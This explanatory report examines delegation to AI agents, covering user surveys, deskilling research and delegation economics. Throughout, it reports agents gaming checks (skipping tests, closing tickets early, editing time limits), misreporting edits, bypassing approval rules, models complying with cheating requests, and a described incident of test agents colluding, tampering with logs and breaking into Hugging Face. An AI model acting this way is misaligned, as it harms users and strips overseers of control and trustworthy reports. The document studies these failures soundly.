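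People most often proposed changing their instructions when asked what they would do differently after a failure, and this made up 36% of the longer-term measures. Those who had seen an agent exceed its authority tended to restrict its permissions, while those who had seen false reports or gamed checks tended to inspect the work themselves. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the job by hand after finding that it had gone beyond a small repair. This person now reads the edits before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and would probably delegate again.

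Both samples lean heavily towards programming. More than half the Reddit posts came from two communities, one for Claude users and one for people who run models on their own computers. Of the people surveyed, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Programmers can list every line an agent changed and undo all the changes, which isn't possible when an agent has been phoning suppliers.

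Users also mainly report what happens to them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 695 publicly documented incidents, some of which harmed people who had never used the agent. In 2025 an engineer at Amazon assigned an agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro, which had inherited the engineer's high level of access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The service's customers could not interrupt the agent or read its log.

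Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both when a person took part in every step and when the agent led. They conclude that more autonomy changes the form of a failure, particularly whether anyone can stop or undo it. The incidents all come from two public databases, which favour events that drew press attention, and a check of records outside the search suggests that the search missed about a quarter of the relevant incidents. But none of the missed incidents the researchers examined needed a new category, so the list of failures looks more reliable than any count based on it.

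### Regretting a run that worked

A user may be unhappy with an agent's method even when the result is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task the students rated it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
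|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their approval. They distinguish this from a loss of trust after a wrong result, and from automation surprise, in which a pilot or other operator can't understand what the machine has just done.

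In a milder case, involving the schedule, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer as well as answering them. One wrote that the agent had created the extra file and "failed to mention" it. The invoice agent similarly edited the refund code and left that out of its report.

The students had asked for the email to be sent as part of the task. One acknowledged this but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail" before a final action. So the students seem to have authorised the email but expected to read it first, and nobody had told the agent that. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email's wording.

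Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted to an action that they couldn't reverse and that another person would see. Students were relaxed about the assignment check, where a mistake could have hurt their grade, so high stakes alone did not have this effect. But in that task the agent only recommended a file for the student to submit, so the tasks also differed in whether the agent acted or just gave advice. Everyone did the tasks in the same order and used the same version of one agent, and the email went to a test account. A larger experiment could separate these explanations by having the agent send some messages that the user could take back and some that they couldn't.

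An evaluator who scored only the finished email would have missed the complaint, because these students also wanted the agent to pause before sending it.

### Passing the check and missing the purpose

A person who delegates usually needs some sign that the work is done, such as a passing test or a closed support ticket. In specification gaming, an agent produces the sign without completing the work. Mittal and colleagues call this "deceptive optimization" and describe a company that measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' problems. The agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. Another user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent set the program to skip them.

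"Deceptive" suggests that the agent intended to mislead. A Reddit post can't establish that, and an agent can game a check without any such intention. Developers commonly train agents by rewarding runs that pass an automatic check. If skipping a test earns the same reward as repairing the program, training reinforces both behaviours. The user may then make matters worse by naming the check as the goal, as in "Make the tests pass", which literally describes what the agent did.

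Other causes can leave an equally bad result, and each needs a different remedy. The invoice program could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Cause | What the agent does | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Changes the test to expect 107.01 | A test that the agent can't edit |
| Misread intent | Corrects new invoices, though the owner also wanted to correct those already sent | A fuller statement of the goal |
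| Forgotten constraint | Edits the refund code, hours after the owner told it not to | Repeating the limit, or blocking access to the file |
| Plain error | Rounds totals to one decimal place instead of two | A test with more varied amounts |

An agent forgets a constraint when the instruction stops affecting the model's output. The record of a long run can grow too long for the model to process at once, so the surrounding software shortens it, and the summary may omit an instruction, such as a sentence about refunds. The instruction can also remain in the record but have too little influence on the output among thousands of lines of newer text.

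Passi and Singh describe a simple error that would be very hard to spot. Another task in the fruit-fly laboratory was to label each video frame of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message and the graph still looks right, and stating the goal more clearly would not prevent the mistake.

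It is often impossible to tell from the result why the agent went wrong. If the agent edits the refund code against instructions, it may have forgotten the instruction, or it may have overridden it to get a failing refund test to pass. The owner could restore the old code and run the task again, repeating the instruction just before the step where the agent made the edit. If the agent now leaves the refund code alone, forgetting is the more likely explanation. If it still edits the code, and does so only when the refund test fails, it is more likely to be gaming the test.

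The fruit-fly shortcut is a doubtful case. The agent passed a check without doing what the check was meant to verify, but it passed by luck, and Passi and Singh give no sign that it used the tolerance to choose its fly. It may have misunderstood the task or taken the easiest way to produce a number. Either way, the benchmark was weak because it tested for a correct average when the laboratory cared about a correct analysis.

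An earlier example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to carry out research from the first idea to the written paper. The team had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A longer limit would have removed the error message but defeated the limit's purpose, which was to stop experiments from running too long. The limit was also set in a file that the system could edit, so it offered little protection against a system that was free to choose its method.

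### Asking for a result and leaving the cheating to the machine

In the cases so far, the person wanted honest work and the agent fell short, but delegation may also change what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

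In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Of those who used the program, some told it which number to report for each possible roll. Others chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, which could be accurate, partly inflated or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

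| How people made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | about 50% |
| Gave the program only a goal | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate at all, and those who did gave almost the same results.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort people feel when they see themselves, or others see them, as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example that a roll of one should be reported as a six. Someone who turns a dial towards profit states an aim that sounds respectable, and the program works out which rolls to misreport, so the person can believe, or claim, that they never asked it to lie.

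The dial itself may exaggerate the effect. The researchers counted only one of its seven positions as honest, so people who chose at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. Participants may also have mistaken a middle setting for a sensible compromise. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported and when they renamed the ends of the dial, but random or half-understood settings would also raise the numbers reported. A vague interface can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected, because the rules were explicit and nobody would write a false one by accident. Handing over the reporting may therefore itself make cheating easier.

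Other results leave the explanation uncertain. About half the participants in the second study delegated, whichever method they were offered. If they had been delegating to avoid blame, more of them should have done so when offered the dial. The researchers also asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern.

The third study tested instructions written in ordinary language, which is how people use agents today. About 25% of the 390 participants asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They asked for no more of it from a machine than from a human assistant. The 15% honesty figure therefore shouldn't be applied to everyone who types a goal into an agent. It may apply better to an owner who types "get this quarter's tax bill as low as you can" and doesn't ask how. That request contains no lie, and an agent could meet it with legitimate deductions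 or with invented expenses.

The outcome then depends on whether the agent refuses. Köbis and colleagues gave the written requests to 975 people and to language models. Many of the people reported the rolls honestly, even though they were paid to follow instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a task that involved declaring earnings subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60% of requests for full evasion. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating or evasion.

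Warnings helped, but general ones had little effect on three of the four models, which still mostly complied in the die task after a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. The most effective warning forbade the exact act, misreporting the die, and came at the end of the user's message. A firm could hardly write such a specific warning for every dishonest shortcut an agent might find. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The people in these experiments also had only a few cents at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how many would cheat when the gain or the risk was large.

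A human assistant who balks at a dishonest request gives the person who made it a chance to reconsider. A machine that complies removes that chance, possibly for a very large number of people at once.

### Agents that attacked the means of scoring them

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI, examined how it happened and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July.

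OpenAI gave the agents a set of cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. It meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* recounts. Within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they then spent days on coordinated attempts to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

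The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring. Both accounts describe specification gaming on a very large scale. The test was supposed to measure skill at solving security problems, but the agents used their skill to get a score. Where a problem had no solution, cheating was the only way to pass.

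Newsbeast's Greek news report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους και «επιτέθηκαν»* puts the number of agents in the attack on Hugging Face at 688. Many of them wrote in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and with few exceptions they joined in anyway. Because these agents knew the limit, misread intent doesn't explain the attack well, and a clearer instruction would probably not have stopped them.

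One agent also appears to have put the group ahead of its own score. Mother Jones reports that it wrote "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, apparently agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. The messages on the board seem to have become instructions that competed with OpenAI's. An evaluator who tested each agent alone would not have seen this.

The investigation's counts of messages and participants are more reliable than its explanations of why the agents acted as they did. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to search it. They noticed no case in which it lied about what it found, but were not confident that they would have caught one. The reasons an agent writes down may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

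The incident should not be treated as typical, because the agents were working on a hacking test, which made an attack a much more obvious option than it would be for an agent repairing invoices. But Newsbeast also reports that OpenAI found agents had cheated on tests unrelated to security, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. The Decoder adds that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Gaming made up only 1.9% of the failures in the Reddit posts, but that figure does not measure how much damage a single case can do.

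## Does relying on agents weaken the skill needed to oversee them?

To tell whether an agent has repaired a program or only stopped its test from failing, someone has to read the code and recognise what is wrong with it. People mostly learn to do that by writing and repairing code themselves, which is the work they now give to agents. Engineers worried about the same loss of skill in automated factories and aircraft decades before language models existed.

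### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope.
2. People keep a skill by using it.
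3. An operator who mostly watches gets little practice at running the process.
4. The machine tends to need help when something unusual has gone wrong, and dealing with that takes more skill than ordinary running.

Automation leaves the operator with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it.

Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. She argued that an expert may perform like a beginner after a long time spent monitoring. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. The automated plants of 1983 still had operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later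 generations would not have those skills.

Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her argument doesn't establish how fast a skill fades, and it applies less to machines that fail often. She accepted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training. Agents still fail often enough to give users some practice, but only with the faults they notice. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected serious faults to be harder to notice.

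### Out of the loop

People who have to take over from a machine they have been supervising often do worse than people who were doing the job all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Its causes include lost skill and poor situation awareness, which means not knowing what the system is doing or what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this.

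In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, a computer program helped people make decisions in a navigation task. When the program failed, people who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had received information passively instead of working with it. The participants had hardly had time to lose a skill, so the experiment shows that people can lose track of a situation they still have the skills to handle.

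Warnings about "deskilling" often merge this effect with two others, although each needs a different remedy:

| Effect | What it would mean for the owner of the invoice program |
|---|---|
| Losing touch with the current task | The owner can read code but hasn't read the agent's latest version |
| Never acquiring a skill | The owner has always used agents and never learned to trace an error |
| Losing a skill | The owner used to trace errors by hand and has become slow or careless at it |

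Someone might need only an afternoon of reading to become familiar with a task again, but learning to trace errors for the first time could take months.

### Not knowing one's own program

The clearest evidence about agents concerns people understanding less of their own work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, including which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed.

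The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap conventionally considered large. They could inspect every edit before accepting it, and the agent summarised its changes. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the task description tended to understand less, but they chose those habits themselves, so the habits may not be the cause.

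Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did only slightly better than those who had used the chatbot, despite starting from better code. Balepur and colleagues also report that agent users did worse than chatbot users whose first games were equally accurate. That comparison is less convincing because the agent made almost all of its users' games accurate, whereas the chatbot users with accurate games were probably the stronger programmers. The researchers used a short quiz to adjust for ability, but this may not have removed the whole difference.

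In the experiment, students who used the agent and knew little about web programming submitted games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their own code less well. This shows why a manager shouldn't judge understanding from results. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment can't show how either compares with working alone. It also used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

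### Learning less in the first place

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people learn a skill when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

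The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them on their own. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

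Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
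| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as people without AI, or better. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin both had ties to Anthropic, although their main result is unfavourable to AI coding products. They expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because an agent's user has even less to think about, but they did not test an agent.

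*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study that tested 55 students straight after their tasks and again 48 hours later. Those who had used ChatGPT got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but remembered less of the content. The gap in recall was the same size at both tests, so they had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. At the later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the other students.

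AI help may also reduce how hard people try afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had received AI help did worse once they had to work without it, and gave up more often. Liu suggests that AI gets people used to immediate answers.

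Junior software developers describe something similar at work. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. One expected never to be as good as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". Such reports can't establish how much people would have learned without AI, and the experiments lasted hours or days. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The records companies collect show people using skills they already have, but provide little evidence of whether newcomers are acquiring them.

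### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence on the loss of an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

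*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

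The study could not separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that the heavier workload might explain the result. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

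Even when using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it. But a change in workload, patients or something else that affected every examination could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

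A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory test.

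| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest change. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

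Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any harm may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may still have been able to search carefully but done so less because they were used to having help. The Norwegian doctors could also have lost some skill and recovered it through practice in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The loss of established skills is therefore plausible but much less certain than the effects on learning.

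### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. They also add a step that depends on machines learning from their operators, which Bainbridge's machines did not do.

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose the invoice agent mentions its refund edits in one report and the owner questions them, but it leaves them out of another and the owner approves at once. Training that counted approvals would favour reports that omit such edits, even if no developer intended this. Later agents would then write smoother summaries and plans that are easier to skim, and their users would check even less.

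The steps in this argument have very different amounts of support:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People review less carefully as a session goes on | Testers in Anthropic's planted-command study caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though the order may not have been random |
| People who hand over work understand it less | One randomised experiment with a coding agent (Balepur and colleagues) |
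| People who hand over work learn less from it | Several randomised experiments, mostly short and with chat assistants |
| Experts lose skills they already have | Mixed results from colonoscopy |
| People with weaker skills catch fewer of an agent's faults | Likely, but these experiments did not measure it |
| Poor approvals train agents that invite poor approvals | Conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" loop |

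The training loop also depends on how heavily developers weight approvals against other signals, such as whether the code works. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback. They worry that this removes a human correction, but it should also reduce the effect of tired users on training.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They also cite self-reports and a small study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, although a difference in brain activity does not by itself show that anyone lost a skill. Some evidence still supports the objection.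 The Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss of skill, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but these wouldn't solve the problem, because people need skill and attention to use an explanation, and a convincing one can increase unwarranted trust. Reviewers may also be tired or unqualified, which better software can't fix.

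The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers make agents follow people's intentions more reliably. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. If developers use user ratings to make agents more reliable, they also depend on the judgement of users, which relying on agents may have weakened.

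### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing some skills matters little. Shen and Tamkin mention that accounting software relieved accountants of raw calculation and gave them more time for tax strategy. They expect programmers to need to remember less of the exact form of commands, and they left such questions out of their quiz. Someone who forgets the name of Python's rounding function can look it up or leave it to the agent.

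That reply fails when people need the skill to check the agent's work. The owner of the invoice program can safely forget how the function is spelled, but needs to remember that rounding each line can give a different total from rounding once at the end. Someone who doesn't know this will see nothing wrong in the agent's edit and have no reason to look anything up. The largest loss among Shen and Tamkin's participants was in finding errors, a skill needed to check an agent's work.

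People who stop doing a task can find it hard to stay good at reviewing it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and raises the question of when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. The article offers no data on lawyers. Still, if people learn to recognise errors by making and correcting their own, a firm that gives all the drafting to agents may eventually run out of good reviewers.

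Bainbridge also argued that if designers install a computer because it decides better than people, a person can't reliably judge whether each decision is right, however much they practise. The firm would then need some other way to check the results.

### Practice, rotation and simulated failures

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that firms rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. None of them tested these remedies.

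After AI arrived at the Polish clinics, doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. This was nearly a test of rotation, though an unplanned one. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it, but if the workload caused it, the study is not evidence about rotation. A proper test would assign some doctors to scheduled practice without AI and compare them with doctors who had none.

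Some kinds of AI might help to train people. In a retrospective study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies. A system that marks polyps shows trainees what they overlooked, but they still do the examination themselves. An agent that writes a whole program leaves much less for a trainee to do, so it may not have the same benefit.

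Aviation is the usual model for practice. The World Economic Forum article compares workers who use AI with pilots and states that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, but it gives no evidence on how well that works. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study was small and did not compare training schedules, but it suggests that practice should concentrate on diagnosis. For a programmer, that would mean finding the cause of a failed test before asking the agent, rather than just typing code by hand.

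Simulators let people practise handling rare failures safely, but Bainbridge warned that they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Another experiment by Casner and colleagues, published in 2013, supports her. Airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as in their regular training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A firm that plants the same few faults in an agent's work every month may train its reviewers to find only those. Bainbridge also opposed making a working machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers can avoid that problem by practising on copies of old work.

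Whether practice is worth the time depends on how much skill it preserves. In the earlier invented example, a person needed 60 minutes to do a task by hand and an average of 23.8 minutes to delegate it, if their checks caught 60% of faults and each missed fault added 300 minutes. Suppose that without practice their catch rate falls to 30%. Delegating then takes an average of 10 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 300) = 31.9 minutes. If doing one task in ten by hand kept the catch rate at 60%, the average across all tasks would be (60 + 9 × 23.8) / 10 = 27.4 minutes, so practice would save time. If it took one task in four, the average would be 32.9 minutes, slightly longer than without practice. Nobody has yet measured how much unaided work a reviewer of AI agents needs to stay good at finding their faults.

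## How can limits be set before an agent starts?

An owner who may miss faults in an agent's work can reduce the damage by restricting the agent before it starts. But restrictions can also prevent useful work. If the owner of the invoice program forbids any change to the refund code, the agent can't repair a fault there. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving managers, regulators and politicians.

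### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal is someone who hands over a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. For example, a salesperson who earns a commission may promise customers too much, and the firm may not find out until the customers complain.

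Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea to AI. They think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly chosen training objective can have a similar effect. They also cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. An agent that habitually rewrites too much code needs much the same limit whatever the cause, unless it also tries to get around the limit.

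Firms often deal with the problem through pay, but an owner can't offer software a bonus, so a branch of the theory without payments is more useful here. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes a principal who commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets a better-informed but biased agent choose from it. Bengt Holmström introduced this model in 1977.

### How much discretion to leave

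Suppose the owner asks an agent to tidy up the invoice program. The right share of the code to rewrite is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Only the agent can work out the right share by reading the code, but it always aims too high by an amount b. The harm from a mistake is the square of the difference between the share rewritten and the right share.

With full discretion, the agent is always wrong by b, so the squared error is b². If b is 0.1, that is 0.01. If the owner fixes the share in advance, the best choice is 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting this slightly biased agent decide therefore produces about one-eighth of the average squared error of deciding without its knowledge.

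A cap at 1 − b, or 0.9, does better still. When the right share is 0.8 or less, the cap makes no difference and the cost is b² as before. When the right share is between 0.8 and 1, the agent stops at 0.9, the middle of that range, and the average cost falls to a third of b². Altogether, for b up to 1/2,

expected cost = (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

which comes to 0.0087 when b is 0.1.

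In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) give a general condition for the best cap. It should equal the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the agent had reached the cap. A cap of 0.9 meets this condition because the agent reaches it when the right share is between 0.8 and 1, and those values average 0.9. A cap of 0.8 would be too low because the agent would reach it whenever the right share was above 0.7, and those values average 0.85.

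| Agent's bias | Best cap | Cost with full discretion | Cost with no discretion | Cost with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.1, the cap reduces the loss from full discretion by only 13%. With a bias of 0.3, an agent with full discretion is worse than a fixed decision, but a capped agent is better than either. With a bias of 0.5, the agent always chooses the cap, so its knowledge is of no use to the owner. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the same pattern in Holmström's model, where the permitted range shrinks as the bias grows until only one decision remains.

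Even the best cap sometimes rules out a choice that both the owner and the agent would prefer, such as going beyond 0.9 when the whole program needs rewriting. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the principal should keep the cap anyway, because without it the agent would choose high values too often.

Later economists asked when a simple range is the best limit. As Ball and Gao recount, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that a range remains best if the agent's bias changes only a little with circumstances. If the bias changes a lot, the principal does better by allowing only two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek found a more general condition, which holds when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

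### Where the theory falls short for AI agents

The calculation depends on knowing the bias, but nobody knows it for an AI agent, and it may vary between tasks or change when the developer updates the model. A cautious guess can make the result worse. If the owner assumes a bias of 0.3 and sets the cap at 0.7, but the true bias is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0153, which is higher than with no cap.

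The agent may also do too much or too little. Mittal and colleagues found reports of agents that did work outside the task and of agents that stopped too early. Laussel and Long studied how tightly voters should restrict a politician whose preferences they don't know, and concluded that it is best to set both a cap and a floor. A floor for the invoice agent could be a requirement to run every test before it reports that the work is done.

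An owner could start with tight limits and relax them as evidence comes in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a standard for this, "justified delegation". It covers the largest class of tasks on which a system can show that it is competent, stays within its authority, leaves evidence of its results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when something goes wrong. The paper presents the standard as a guide to judgement that nobody has yet turned into a measurement.

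The model's single dimension is an even bigger simplification. An agent that repairs the invoice program chooses a rounding rule, which files to edit, which tests to run and what to report. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that with two decisions, the principal can do better by linking them than by capping each one separately. But the principal still has to know in advance which decisions the agent will face, and the choice about refunds arose only during the run.

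Holmström's agent also knows the right answer, whereas the invoice agent may have to look up the tax rule or ask the bookkeeper. Ball and Gao study an agent who starts without the answer and decides how much effort to put into finding it. The best set of permitted decisions may then exclude the one the agent would choose without investigating, to make guessing less attractive. An AI agent doesn't weigh effort as an employee does, but an owner could apply the same idea by refusing any repair that doesn't cite the tax rule that supports it.

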